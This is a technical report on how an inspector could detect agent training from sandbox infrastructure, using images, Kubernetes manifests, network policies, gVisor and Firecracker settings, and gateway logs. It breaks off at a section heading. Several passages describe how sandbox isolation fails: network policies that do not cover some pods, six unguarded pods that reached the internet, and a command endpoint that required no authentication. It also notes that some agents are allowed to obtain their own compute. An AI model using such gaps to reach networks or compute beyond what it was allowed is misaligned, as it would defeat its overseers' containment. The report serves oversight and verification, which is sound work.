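In one week in early 2026, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, while its microVMs used their two base images, 53,590 workspaces and 4,889 snapshots (saved states of a sandbox). DeepSeek also used 103 toolkits. Excluding the toolkits, the files totaled more than 130 TB.

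That makes 155,761 workspaces, about twice the 74,379 tasks in the ten collections that Tencent's engineers listed. As with the largest public collections, the number suggests that they are for training.

The variety of environments also suggests a general system. Huang and colleagues mention programming puzzles, repairs to whole software projects, security exercises, office-style computer use, Android development and a chess application. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds imitations of business software. DeepSeek collects records of its employees and partners using its models at work, identifies the programs the models used, and builds mock versions that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output. Under a rule like Aguirre's, a large set of imitation office systems would matter more than another ten thousand Python projects.

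The workspaces alone don't prove agent training, because a company that runs other companies' software tests could easily have 100,000 equally varied ones. But such a company would have less reason to imitate business software, and no obvious reason to stack a harness on its customers' code.

An inspector should also be careful about counting each workspace as a separate task. DeepSeek's pipeline repairs faulty environments and packages them again, so one task may have several workspaces. The count includes workspaces used for evaluation as well as training, but leaves out DSec's one-shot jobs and full virtual machines, which Huang and colleagues did not measure.

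I would expect an inspector to get the most from the shortest list.

DeepSeek keeps its harness in 103 toolkits, which a small team could read in days, unlike the 155,761 workspaces. The toolkits' version history would also show when the company introduced or replaced an agent tool.

### Long-lived, idle and started by the thousand

The median container lasted 17.4 minutes and the median microVM 15.5 minutes. At least 1% of each lasted more than three hours. Attempts in one of the *LEGO-RL* training runs took a similar time, about 15 minutes on average, and the agent was working for 91% of that time.

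Lifetimes like these are weak evidence, because a large project's tests can take as long. Processor use is better evidence, because a test suite normally keeps the processor busy, while a sandbox used by an agent is mostly idle as the model writes its next command. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, averaged over their lives. A programmer's remote workspace is also idle most of the time, but a typical container job at DeepSeek requests thousands of sandboxes at once, which programmers don't do with workspaces. The largest jobs request up to 32,000.

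Huang and colleagues call this combination unusual for conventional services. An inspector with usage graphs but no images or transcripts could therefore make a reasonable case that agents were running. The inspector could not tell from the graphs whether DeepSeek was training the agents or evaluating them, because its evaluations use sandboxes in much the same way.

The number of sandboxes per image might help identify training jobs. Within a single job, the median container image was used for three sandboxes, and a tenth of the images were used for 28 or more. The median microVM image was used for one sandbox, and a tenth were used for three or more. A training job would normally start several sandboxes from each task's image, one for each attempt, so a median of one suggests that many microVM images had another purpose, such as evaluation or preparing new environments. But these figures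 combine all the jobs in a week, and an inspector would need separate figures for each job to tell which ones looked like training.

One unit of DSec has nearly 160 machines and starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. DeepSeek has several such units. By comparison, Amazon's figure of 3.1 million environments covers two weeks, though it counts only training runs. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, demand had grown by V4.1 to millions of sandboxes running at once.

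No inspector can examine every sandbox, but a random sample can be enough to find a rare violation. If one sandbox in a thousand belonged to a kind of training that the rule prohibited, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the inspector would still have to recognise it. Since sandboxes in the same job tend to resemble one another, it might be more efficient to sample jobs first and then look at a few sandboxes from each.

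### Paused sandboxes and saved sessions

A DSec sandbox can keep its state through an interruption in training as well as between calls. When another job takes over the GPUs, the trainer asks DSec to pause all of the interrupted run's sandboxes. For a container, DSec freezes the processes and frees most of their memory. For a microVM, it saves the memory and execution state to a snapshot and shuts the virtual machine down. The next request to the sandbox resumes it from the point where it stopped.

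An inspector who counted only running virtual machines would miss the paused ones. But a saved microVM contains the memory of a session in progress, which may show what an agent was doing far better than the image the microVM started from. The pause requests are also useful because they link a group of sandboxes to a specific GPU job.

DSec can also save a sandbox's disk as the starting point for new sandboxes, using a function called `pack_diff` that stores only what has changed. DeepSeek lets agents build environments this way. An agent installs the software, tries it out and saves the result, and other agents can then train in it. Huang and colleagues point out that this needs no separate process for building images.

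It also means there may be no build file. The Django image in the previous section was informative largely because its setup script was still inside. A snapshot shows which files the agent added, changed or deleted, but the inspector has to work out why. DeepSeek also removes build leftovers before it saves an environment.

Ordinary software companies can do the same thing on a small scale. Docker has a command that turns a container's changes into a new image, and its documentation suggests using it for debugging or for moving a working dataset to another server. So an image without a build file is not suspicious in itself. The command leaves out data in mounted volumes, so if a developer had mounted the harness as a volume, the new image would contain the agent's work but not its tools.

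The construction process leaves other records, however. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes it for coding tasks:

1. One agent checks that a project can run in a container, picks a starting point in its history, designs a task and writes a construction report.
2. A second agent installs the dependencies, writes the tests and the task description, and packages the environment as a new image layer.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
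4. Another agent reviews the environment and the attempts. If it finds faults, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again.

An inspector could learn from the construction reports and reviews what each environment is for, which is often unclear from a build file. DeepSeek also gives written rules to the agents that build the environments, and it has an internal platform that checks the finished environments and exports them for training and evaluation. That platform's catalogue would be a better place for an inspector to start than the snapshots.

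Building environments can also be a form of agent training. DeepSeek has its model construct tasks, scores them for difficulty and correctness, and uses the scores to train the model to construct better ones. A sandbox that seems to be for preparing training material may therefore be one where the model is being trained.

### The only way in

DeepSeek runs its trainers on trusted GPU servers. The sandboxes run elsewhere, because they execute whatever code a model writes and may have access to outside networks. The trainers and sandboxes can communicate only through a gateway, which Huang and colleagues call the apiserver. It handles requests to create a sandbox, run a command in it or stream its output.

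A log kept there could show much that the images do not. The creation requests would list each sandbox's workspace, toolkits and initial network rules. A series of commands to the same sandbox would show that it persisted and that the work took several steps, and the times between commands would help distinguish a model from a script. DSec also checks the identity of every caller that tries to create or delete a sandbox, so the inspector could ask which requests came from a training framework and which from an evaluation.

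The caller may even be an agent. DSec lets authorised agents and harnesses set up their own projects within a larger one and pass on part of its resources, under the same permission system that people use. A record of an AI system obtaining and managing its own computers would be quite significant for a rule about autonomy, and no container image could provide it.

When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80% full, DSec sends some of the new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. A search of DeepSeek's data centre would not find those sandboxes, but inspecting the gateway would also cover them, because requests for all sandboxes start there.

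The gateway keeps no information about individual sandboxes, so an inspector would need a separate log. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one that permanently records, in order, every command run in each sandbox and its result. DeepSeek used it to resume interrupted work without running the same commands twice, to trace the origin of changes, and to replay past sessions. An inspector could replay a sample of sessions to check the records against what the commands actually do.

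V4.1 weakened one of the reasons for keeping this log, because the sandbox and the worker container now preserve an interrupted rollout themselves. The gateway log might also contain fewer commands now. When the harness ran beside the trainer, every command had to cross to the sandbox, but a harness inside the sandbox can run commands locally. The worker would probably have the better record, because according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* it converts the interactions of all the harnesses into a common format and communicates with the trainer.

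Other developers' systems also have points where an inspector could collect logs, though sometimes more than one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a service in which a program sends its commands directly to the cluster that runs the sandbox, so an inspector might have to collect logs from several clusters. *LEGO-RL* records the traffic between the harness and the model. For every piece of text the model produces, the framework stores the probability the model gave it, which the trainer needs to calculate the update. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the tests passed has little use for these probabilities, so finding them would be much stronger evidence of training than finding the sandbox. However, the same software also runs evaluations and might store the probabilities then by default.

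## Amazon's platform: Kubernetes settings and what they enforced

DeepSeek wrote its own scheduler, but Amazon runs its training sandboxes on ordinary Kubernetes, so an inspector could read their settings with standard tools. Amazon calls its sandbox service Sandman. Yan and colleagues report 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026.

Each sandbox is a pod. Sandman sends the pod's settings to Kubernetes, which keeps them only as long as the pod exists. An inspector could list the settings of every running sandbox, but for sandboxes that no longer exist would need the cluster's audit log, which records requests to Kubernetes. Amazon's engineers used such logs, along with job logs, to count the 13,516 pods that Sandman created for rollouts in one stress test.

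### One pod, line by line

This manifest is invented, but it follows Yan and colleagues' description of the current version of Sandman:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: rollout-58213
  labels:
    egress: denied
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: v1
    kind: Pod
    name: grpo-trainer-07
    uid: 6f1c...
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  initContainers:
  - name: outbound-guard
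    image: registry.example/guard@sha256:a07e...
    securityContext:
      capabilities: {add: ["NET_ADMIN"]}
  - name: inbound-guard
    image: registry.example/guard@sha256:a07e...
    securityContext:
      capabilities: {add: ["NET_ADMIN"]}
  containers:
  - name: sandbox
    image: registry.example/django-13371@sha256:91bc...
    command: ["python3", "/opt/execd/execd.py"]
    resources:
      requests: {cpu: "2", memory: 8Gi}
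      limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 8Gi}
    volumeMounts:
    - name: execd
      mountPath: /opt/execd
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: execd
    image:
      reference: registry.example/execd@sha256:c3d2...
```

The most useful lines for an inspector are under `ownerReferences`. Amazon uses them so that Kubernetes deletes the sandboxes when someone deletes the trainer's pod. They also link each sandbox to the job that requested it. The owner's name includes GRPO, a learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The name is weak evidence because a developer could have called the pod anything. But Kubernetes assigns the `uid`, which the inspector can use to find the owner's settings, including its image, start command and GPUs.

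The command and mount settings show that the pod runs execd, Amazon's mounted program for running commands sent over the network, instead of the image's own start command. Execd keeps one command line open throughout, so the working folder, environment and background programs persist from one command to the next. That is good evidence of multi-step work, though a remote workspace for programmers might contain something similar. Yan and colleagues plan to publish execd's code, which would help inspectors recognise copies at other companies.

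The two guards are init containers, which run and finish before the main container starts. They have `NET_ADMIN`, the permission to change network rules. The outbound guard blocks all outgoing traffic except replies, and the inbound guard limits who can connect to execd. The main container doesn't have `NET_ADMIN`, so a model working in it can't undo the rules. Such guards suggest that the developer expects to run code it doesn't trust, whether for training, evaluation or a commercial product. The manifest gives only the guards' names and images, so an inspector would have to open the guard image to find out what it blocks.

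The line about the service account leaves the pod without Kubernetes credentials, which a model could otherwise use to start more pods. DeepSeek, by contrast, lets some agents manage their own computing resources.

The resource lines reserve two processors and 8 GiB of memory, even when the sandbox is idle. A sample of 198 pods used an average of 10.5% of the reserved processor time and 1.9% of the reserved memory. The reservation alone is very weak evidence of agent training, because operators of ordinary services also set requests equal to limits.

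The manifest doesn't include the model, the task's instructions or a limit on turns. In Amazon's system, the programs that pass the model's commands to execd, the learner (the program that updates the weights) and the servers that run the model all run outside the sandboxes.

### How Kubernetes blocks traffic, and when it doesn't

The label `egress: denied` has no effect unless some other software acts on it. The usual way to do that in Kubernetes is a network policy, a separate object that selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may make. This invented one would cover the pod above:

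```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-outbound
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      egress: denied
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

The network policy applies to outgoing traffic and lists no permitted addresses, so it should block all outgoing connections. But according to the official Kubernetes documentation, *Network Policies*, enforcement depends on the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other and to the outside. If the plugin doesn't support network policies, the policy has no effect. An inspector who finds a strict policy also needs to know which plugin the cluster uses.

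Even with a suitable plugin, one policy isn't enough to work out what a pod can reach:

- A pod can make any outgoing connection until some policy selects it and restricts outgoing traffic.
- Policies add up. If one allows nothing and another allows everything, the pod can reach everything, so the inspector needs every policy that applies to the pod.
- A policy takes time to come into force. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy can run unprotected for a while, and Kubernetes doesn't report when the processing is complete.
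- With most plugins, a policy doesn't cover pods that share their host machine's network address. The inspector would have to check each manifest for that setting.

Network policies also cannot log which connections they allowed or blocked. To learn what a sandbox contacted, an inspector would need other records, such as those from the plugin or a firewall.

Network policies are easy to misread. Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* explains how to train a model with sandboxes on Google's Kubernetes service, and describes its network policy as strict isolation. The policy blocks only the address of the server from which a program could get cloud credentials. This is a sensible defence against credential theft, but a model could still download files from most of the internet. The policy also applies only to pods with a certain label, which the tutorial's template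 doesn't give them. Google's platform may add the label automatically, but if it doesn't, the policy covers no pods.

At Amazon, Sandman doesn't have permission to create network policies on the shared cluster, so it installs its rules inside each pod. An inspector who searched only for network policies might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the sandboxes were open to the internet when the guards were blocking their access.

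### Six pods with the wrong label

While checking tasks before training, Amazon's engineers found the six pods that had reached the internet despite their labels. The check runs a task's tests on the human solution, which should pass, and on an empty one, which should fail. A version of the provider, the component that creates pods, had created these six without installing the block.

Yan and colleagues report that the other 2,540 pods with the same label in that part of the cluster had the guard, so the fault was limited to these six. An inspector choosing pods at random from all 2,546 would have needed to test about 1,000 of them for a 95% chance of hitting one of the six. Finding out which versions of the provider were in use and testing a few pods from each would be much less work.

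The corrected provider, which allows the label only if it also installs the rules, passed tests with real connections. Since the guards are init containers, an inspector can now check the manifest for both the label and the outbound guard, and would have reason to suspect a pod that has the label but no guard. Even when both are present, the guard might not work, which only a connection attempt would reveal.

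The settings changed over time. Yan and colleagues divide the 122 training runs into four campaigns, A to D. The outbound guard is now standard for software-engineering tasks, but the 48 runs in campaigns A and B didn't have it. By the published counts, those runs used about 293,000 sandboxes, or 9% of the total. An inspector who assumed that the current settings had applied throughout those two weeks would be wrong about all of these sandboxes.

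Sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked could still receive commands from outside. In an earlier test, the engineers ran commands in them from an unrelated pod, which worked because execd didn't require callers to identify themselves. It now requires a separate password-like token for each sandbox. The engineers saw no sign that anyone had exploited the gap, but they hadn't audited past use, and there are no logs of past requests to execd. A transcript from the harness would therefore show what the model did in a sandbox, but it wouldn't rule out that another program had also run commands there.

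### Asking the sandbox itself

Amazon's engineers also wrote a probe, a short program that runs inside a sandbox before grading and compares the actual conditions with the declared ones. It checks outgoing network access, processor and memory limits, the user's identity, the time limit and a few settings that can change test results, such as the time zone.

They had a practical reason to write it. When they tested the human solutions to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, 15 passed under some and failed under others. For 11 of those, the result depended on whether outgoing traffic was blocked. A sandbox with the wrong network settings can therefore give a model the wrong score, which a developer would want to know about even if they never expected an inspection.

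To test the probe, the engineers declared wrong values for the time limit and another setting on 240 new pods, and the probe rejected every one. Among 7,514 stored readings, it had also found 116 in which the memory didn't match the declaration (16 GiB against 8). An inspector could learn more from a file of such readings than from the manifests, because each reading describes a running sandbox.

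The probe can't verify a setting that nobody declared, and it doesn't check the image's digest. It is the developer's own software, so an inspector who didn't trust the developer would want to run a separate probe. Amazon added the probe after the four campaigns had run, so there are no readings for the 3.13 million sandboxes.

Adding both guards raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 seconds to 3.7 seconds. A developer might leave them out just to save that time, so open internet access is little evidence that the developer wanted its agents to use it.

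### Training or a large evaluation?

Four features of Amazon's training runs distinguish an agent's work from most ordinary software testing: many sandboxes started from the same image within seconds, a second sandbox for grading, ownership by a trainer, and long waits for the model. They are much less useful for distinguishing training from a large evaluation, which an inspector would need to do under a rule against training agents.

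For GRPO, Amazon's trainer usually makes eight attempts at each task. In campaign A, about 80% of a run's repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request for that image. When two runs started together, requests reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second.

But Amazon's engineers also made eight attempts at each of 112 tasks when they tested models after one set of training runs. Evaluations can cause bursts of requests just as large. One evaluation sent so many requests at once that it overwhelmed the cluster's checks on new pods and disrupted other jobs, with an estimated loss of up to 1,145 GPU-hours.

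**A second sandbox for grading.** The grader needs a clean sandbox because the agent may have altered the one it worked in. This is equally true in an evaluation, and Amazon graded all of those 112 tasks in fresh pods. Training also doesn't require a second sandbox. Google's tutorial scores the model in the same sandbox, by whether its script ran without an error.

**Ownership by a trainer** is the best of the four because it leads the inspector to another machine. An evaluation's sandboxes would belong to an evaluation program, which has no learner. Most of Amazon's training runs used 16 GPUs, eight for the learner and eight to run the model, whereas two evaluation jobs in its incident records used eight each. An inspector who followed a sandbox's owner reference to a job with a learner would have strong evidence of training. However, a trainer may also pause to evaluate the model it is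 training, so some of the sandboxes it owns may be for evaluation.

Sampled sandboxes from campaigns C and D spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action. This share depends on how fast the model writes and how long the commands take, so it would be about the same if the same model attempted the same tasks in an evaluation. It could also be high for an agent working for customers. In an announcement of software for running such agents, Kubernetes (2026) expects them to be "mostly idle except for brief bursts of activity".

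The four features also tend to occur together, because any system that runs an agent on graded tasks produces most of them. Finding all four should make an inspector much more confident that agents are running. It should barely change the odds that the agents are being trained rather than evaluated, unless the owner also has a learner.

How often a job reuses an image is a better sign. The last column below shows the number of rollout sandboxes in each campaign divided by its runs and tasks.

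| Campaign | Tasks | Runs | Rollout sandboxes | Grading sandboxes | Rollout sandboxes per task in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 32 | 79,861 | 113,407 | 104 |
| B | 24 | 16 | 40,136 | 59,164 | 105 |
| C | 88 | 35 | 396,810 | 568,930 | 129 |
| D | 88 | 39 | 720,332 | 1,147,595 | 210 |

Amazon's training runs used each image more than a hundred times, while an evaluation with eight attempts per task would use each image about eight times, or somewhat more with retries. An evaluator could reach the same number as Amazon by testing many versions of a model, but the inspector would then have good reason to ask what was changing the model between tests. The timing might also differ. Amazon's trainer usually used four tasks for each weight update and returned to them later, while an evaluation would tend to go through its whole list and stop.

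Not every sandbox in a launch log contains an agent. To find out how conditions affect test results, Amazon's engineers graded all 500 human solutions at least twice under each of 16 combinations of settings, for a total of at least 16,000 gradings without a model. In the log, these would look like repeated evaluations of a model on all of SWE-bench Verified, except that the grading sandboxes would have no matching rollout sandboxes.

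### Training on an evaluation set

All 122 of Amazon's runs trained on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark's name on an image doesn't show whether the image was used for training or evaluation. Campaign A held out 27 tasks to test the model after training. Google's tutorial even trains a model on a single Django task from the "test" split of another SWE-bench collection.

Training on a benchmark makes a developer's score on it less credible, but a developer who only wants to test a training system doesn't need a credible score and may prefer well-known tasks with images that already work.

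A collection of 20,000 images suggests training, but a small collection isn't evidence against it, because Amazon made 48 training runs with just 24 tasks.

### Sandboxes with "agent" in the name

Other developers don't need to build a service like Sandman. Agent-sandbox is an open-source Kubernetes project for running isolated environments that keep their state. It adds four types of object to a cluster:

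- A Sandbox is one long-running pod with a stable name and, if needed, permanent storage.
- A SandboxTemplate is a reusable set of settings, including the image and, optionally, network rules.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a given number of sandboxes from one template running and ready.
- A SandboxClaim is a request for one of them.

The full name of the first type is `sandboxes.agents.x-k8s.io`. Kubernetes' *Overview* of the project gives a command that an inspector could run in seconds to check whether a cluster has that type.

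A positive result is weaker evidence of agent training than the project's name implies. The same overview lists reinforcement learning and evaluation among the project's uses, but also workspaces for programmers, notebooks for data analysis and small databases. Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of the software, tells customers that it isn't limited to AI agents despite its name. A negative result is even less informative, because Sandman creates ordinary pods and doesn't use these types, so the check could have missed all 3.13 million of Amazon's sandboxes.

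The names users choose for their own objects vary just as much. Kubernetes' official example, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Ray and Agent Sandbox*, uses a template called "ray-python-template" and a pool of five sandboxes called "ray-pool". (Ray is a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines.) Those settings contain no reference to training, because the episodes and rewards are in a script that runs elsewhere. Google's template is called "swe-bench-django", which sounds like an evaluation, but the tutorial uses it for training.

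Google's example also shows that a developer can train in sandboxes without training an agent in the usual sense. The model writes one script, the sandbox runs it, and the model gets a score, with no chance to see the result and try again. A tool-only rule might well permit this as a way to train a better code writer. The template and the warm pool would look much the same if the model took fifty actions in each sandbox, so an inspector would need the training script or a count of the commands to tell the difference.

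The size of a warm pool can be a clue to training. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox RL* describes a package that runs both evaluation and reinforcement learning, and recommends different settings for each. For evaluation, it recommends one ready sandbox per image, on the assumption that each image holds one task, which is tried once. In reinforcement learning, many rollouts need the same image at the same time, so the package can keep a sandbox ready for each rollout. A pool of ten sandboxes is therefore some evidence of training if their image holds a single bug, but not if it is a general Python image, because a notebook service might keep a similar pool. A small pool isn't evidence of evaluation, since the package's default settings keep pools small to save money.

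The number of sandboxes can differ greatly from the number of rollouts. The package has an experimental option to clean a sandbox and reuse it for the next attempt. In a test with 50 problems and 40 rollouts of each, it made 81 claims with this option and 1,987 without it. An inspector who counted claims in the run with reuse would have underestimated the rollouts by a factor of about 25. Warm pools can instead lead to an overestimate. In one of Amazon's tests, Sandman created 891 pods for a pool and never used 450 of them.

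Labels can be much more direct evidence. The package labels its pods "agent-sandbox-rl", though it does this for evaluations too. It also gives all the pods from one run the same identifier, which helps an inspector group them. *RL training*, a guide from CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, suggests tagging sandboxes with "rl-training", the model's name and the run's identifier in Weights & Biases, a service that records the progress of training. CoreWeave's software turns these tags into labels on the pods. Users write the tags to find and delete thousands of sandboxes, so an honest developer's labels are likely to be informative. But missing labels mean little, because they are optional and a developer could remove them without affecting the training.

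An inspector could use the run identifier to find better evidence than the label itself provides. If a developer has an active Weights & Biases run, CoreWeave's software by default sends figures on the sandboxes to that run, including the average number of commands in each sandbox. CoreWeave suggests plotting that average against the training step to see how the agent's use of tools changes as it learns. Such a chart would show both that the model worked in several steps and that it was in training, which neither a manifest nor a warm pool can establish. The developer can turn off the reporting with one setting.

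## What the choice of gVisor or a microVM shows

By April 2026 Tencent was running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. But the use of gVisor is weak evidence of agent training, because Tan and colleagues chose it for reasons that would suit almost any company that runs code it doesn't trust. It isolates the code, fits into existing Docker and Kubernetes systems, and runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas microVMs usually need a physical server.

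The drawback is that gVisor imitates Linux imperfectly. To find out how much this mattered, Tencent's engineers ran the tests for 74,379 tasks in both ordinary containers and gVisor. All 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified passed in ordinary containers, so the runs apparently used known solutions rather than a model's.

| | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary containers | 86.78% |
| gVisor before fixes | 85.18% |
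| gVisor after fixes | 86.91% |

The fixes recovered about 1,290 tasks, roughly nine in ten of them from two collections, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL. These collections can contain many tasks from one project, so a single fault can break hundreds of tasks. gVisor's final lead of 0.13 percentage points is only about 97 tasks, and some tests pass or fail by chance. For example, one test for Jekyll, a website generator, fails about a third of the time in any environment.

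For software tasks like these, a developer would therefore get nearly the same scores with either kind of isolation. An inspector can't infer from gVisor that the tasks are unusual, or from ordinary containers that no agent is running.

### Faults in terminals and build tools

The faults that the engineers found reveal more about what was happening in the sandboxes. In every agent container, tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, was using 96.6% of a processor core. It was checking which of its connections were ready, over and over without a pause, because gVisor returned a wrong result each time. After the fix, its processor use fell to zero.

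gVisor also handled some terminal signals wrongly. For example, it didn't tell running programs when their terminal had closed. An automated test job rarely needs an interactive terminal, so a company that keeps running into such faults probably has people or agents typing commands. A company that rents out remote workspaces would run into them too.

The build tools had a different problem, which was timing. A test of the Android version of Thunderbird, an email program, often failed under gVisor because one part of the build was deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. The same command failed in five of seven attempts in an ordinary container, so gVisor's slower system calls had only made the conflict more likely. The engineers fixed it by splitting the command in two. CMake, another build tool, had a similar fault. Finding such a split command in a test script would tell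 an inspector very little, because any software team might have needed it.

### Why two developers use virtual machines

Reflection, which developed the Beam model, first used only gVisor. It then added tasks that need several containers, which it starts with Docker Compose. The agent works in one container, and the others run services that it may use but shouldn't alter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a growing number of tasks ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs under gVisor. Reflection moved these tasks to Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, and kept gVisor for the rest.

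Reflection chose between gVisor and microVMs by how well each task ran, so an inspector who found both there could not conclude that one was for training and the other for evaluation. Evaluation was part of the reason for the change, because the troublesome tasks included important outside benchmarks.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used Firecracker microVMs for Kimi K3. Moonshot and the open-source group kvcache-ai released the sandbox platform, AgentENV, on 27 July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer's analysis of Moonshot's report and code, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains that when the sandboxes were containers, aggressive agents had crashed or frozen the shared kernel. In a microVM, an agent can mount disks, start containers or run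 further virtual machines without using the host's kernel.

Stronger isolation also guards against crashes that agents cause by accident. At DeepSeek, one agent ran an ordinary text search over every file it could see, including special files that expose the kernel's internal data, and triggered a kernel bug.

Moonshot's training and evaluation used 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, an average of 34 per image. This is more than a single evaluation would normally need, but the total covers both training and evaluation, and probably many versions of the model. These counts are still much better evidence of training than the use of Firecracker.

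### DeepSeek's four types of sandbox

DeepSeek doesn't use one kind of isolation for everything. Huang and colleagues match four types of sandbox to kinds of task and rate them on several scales, here converted to numbers from 0 to 3:

| Type | Isolation | Overhead | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | 0 | 0 | Programming puzzles, short GPU programs |
| Container | 2 | 1 | Software engineering, general tool use |
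| Firecracker microVM | 3 | 2 | Security exercises, computer use |
| Full virtual machine | 3 | 3 | Complete commercial operating systems, graphics |

In DeepSeek's system, function calls are one-shot jobs. A full virtual machine can run an operating system such as Android, which a Linux container or one of DeepSeek's Firecracker microVMs can't replace.

At DeepSeek, the type of sandbox is a clue to the kind of task. Many Android machines would suggest that a model is practising on phone software, though a company that tests phone apps would also have them. The type of sandbox doesn't show whether a model is being trained or evaluated.

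Cost also affects the choice. One of DeepSeek's machines has run at least 3,200 containers, or 800 microVMs. A developer with a limited budget might put security exercises in containers even if a microVM would be safer.

An inspector who looks only at the physical server could also misidentify the sandbox type. DeepSeek's containers run inside full virtual machines, which protect the server. A list of processes on the server would show the virtual machines, and the inspector would have to look inside them to find the containers.

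### Reading the settings

In Kubernetes, a manifest names a runtime class, such as "gvisor" or "kata-fc", and the administrator chooses that name. A separate object links the name to a handler, and a configuration file on each machine links the handler to a program. The inspector needs the manifest, the object and the configuration file to be sure which isolation software a pod uses. gVisor's options are usually in a file on the machine too, so the manifest may not show them.

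Firecracker's settings are easier to read. This invented example follows DeepSeek's arrangement of disks:

```
{
  "boot-source": {"kernel_image_path": "/srv/vmlinux"},
  "machine-config": {"vcpu_count": 2, "mem_size_mib": 4096},
  "drives": [
    {"drive_id": "base", "path_on_host": "/srv/ubuntu.img",
     "is_root_device": true, "is_read_only": true},
    {"drive_id": "work", "path_on_host": "/srv/task-0417.img",
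     "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": false},
    {"drive_id": "docker", "path_on_host": "/srv/docker-0417.img",
     "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": false}
  ],
  "network-interfaces": [
    {"iface_id": "eth0", "host_dev_name": "tap7"}
  ]
}
```

The inspector can check the same three features in both programs:

| Feature | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Writable storage | The overlay option, and any writable mounts in the container's settings | A drive with `is_read_only` set to false |
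| Network device | The network option set to "sandbox" or "host" | An entry under `network-interfaces` |
| Resumable state | A saved checkpoint | Saved files for memory and machine state, plus the matching disks |

**Storage.** By default, gVisor puts changes to the container's main file system in a temporary layer that disappears with the container, but a writable mount can keep files for longer. In the Firecracker example, each drive is a file on the host, so the inspector can open `task-0417.img` and see what has changed. The third drive holds Docker's data, so the sandbox can start its own containers. This fits multi-container agent tasks, but ordinary testing services also run Docker inside virtual machines.

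**Network.** When gVisor's network setting is "sandbox", gVisor handles the traffic with its own code, but a program inside may still be able to reach the whole internet. The value "host" uses the host's network directly, and "none" allows only connections within the sandbox. In Firecracker, an entry under `network-interfaces` gives the microVM a network card, and rules on the host determine what it can reach. A microVM without a card can still take commands over a direct channel to the host, so a missing card isn't evidence that no model is working there. DeepSeek uses such a channel in its own virtual machines.

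The Firecracker settings file can't show whether anyone has paused the microVM and saved a snapshot to resume from, because a separate request creates the snapshot. An inspector would have to look for the snapshot files or a log of such requests.

kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* documentation lists commands to pause and resume a sandbox and extend its lifetime, and describes how to fork one, which means copying it while it runs. Moonshot used each operation for a particular purpose. It paused a sandbox when the trainer set an unfinished attempt aside. It forked a finished sandbox so that the grader could work on a copy without changing the original, and it used snapshots to recover from failures.

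A log showing thousands of sandboxes pausing together and resuming after the model's weights changed would be strong evidence of training. The pause command alone is weak evidence, because a hosting company could use it to save money on sandboxes its customers aren't using.

### The same software in ordinary cloud services

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand. Google developed gVisor and has used it in Cloud Run, which hosts customers' web applications. Both services need to isolate customers' programs from one another. Kubernetes' *Firecracker Sandbox* guide recommends combining Kata and Firecracker for Lambda-type workloads, since a microVM starts in about an eighth of a second.

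Companies also use microVMs to run finished agents. *Tide* (2026), a paper on saving memory in such systems, explains that hosted agent products give each agent its own microVM because one machine serves many customers. Each microVM contains the harness, files and tools, so an inspector would find much the same contents as in a training sandbox, even if the company never changed the model's weights.

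A commercial sandbox can also have the same settings as a training sandbox. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a product with a command line, files that persist over many turns, and a network connection that is off unless the customer lists permitted addresses. These are most of the features an inspector would look for in a training sandbox. They therefore add almost nothing as evidence of training, though they would matter a good deal under a rule against autonomous agents of any kind.

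A company may use the same sandbox system to serve customers and to train agents. Alibaba Cloud built one with Moonshot for Kimi's agent products, which handle tens of thousands of requests at once. It also cites the needs of reinforcement learning. An inspector who traced a sandbox to that system would still have to find out whether it was started for a customer or for training.

The absence of special isolation is also weak evidence. Amazon's 122 training runs used plain containers, partly because microVMs would have required physical servers or virtual machines that can run other virtual machines. Among the developers described here, Tencent and Reflection use gVisor, DeepSeek and Moonshot use Firecracker, and Amazon used neither. Knowing that a company trains agents therefore does little to help predict its isolation software, so the likelihood ratio for any of these choices should be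 close to 1.

The choice is also easy to change. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation lists ordinary containers, gVisor and Kata as interchangeable runtimes, so a developer could switch between them without changing the agent or its training.

Software made specifically for training would be more informative. *NitroBox*, a research system for large-scale reinforcement learning, is based on the observation that existing sandboxes include features that training doesn't need, such as support for many separate customers. If a company installed a sandbox without those features, there would be fewer explanations other than training, though the company might still be using it for evaluation.

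### Patches, compatibility records and routing rules

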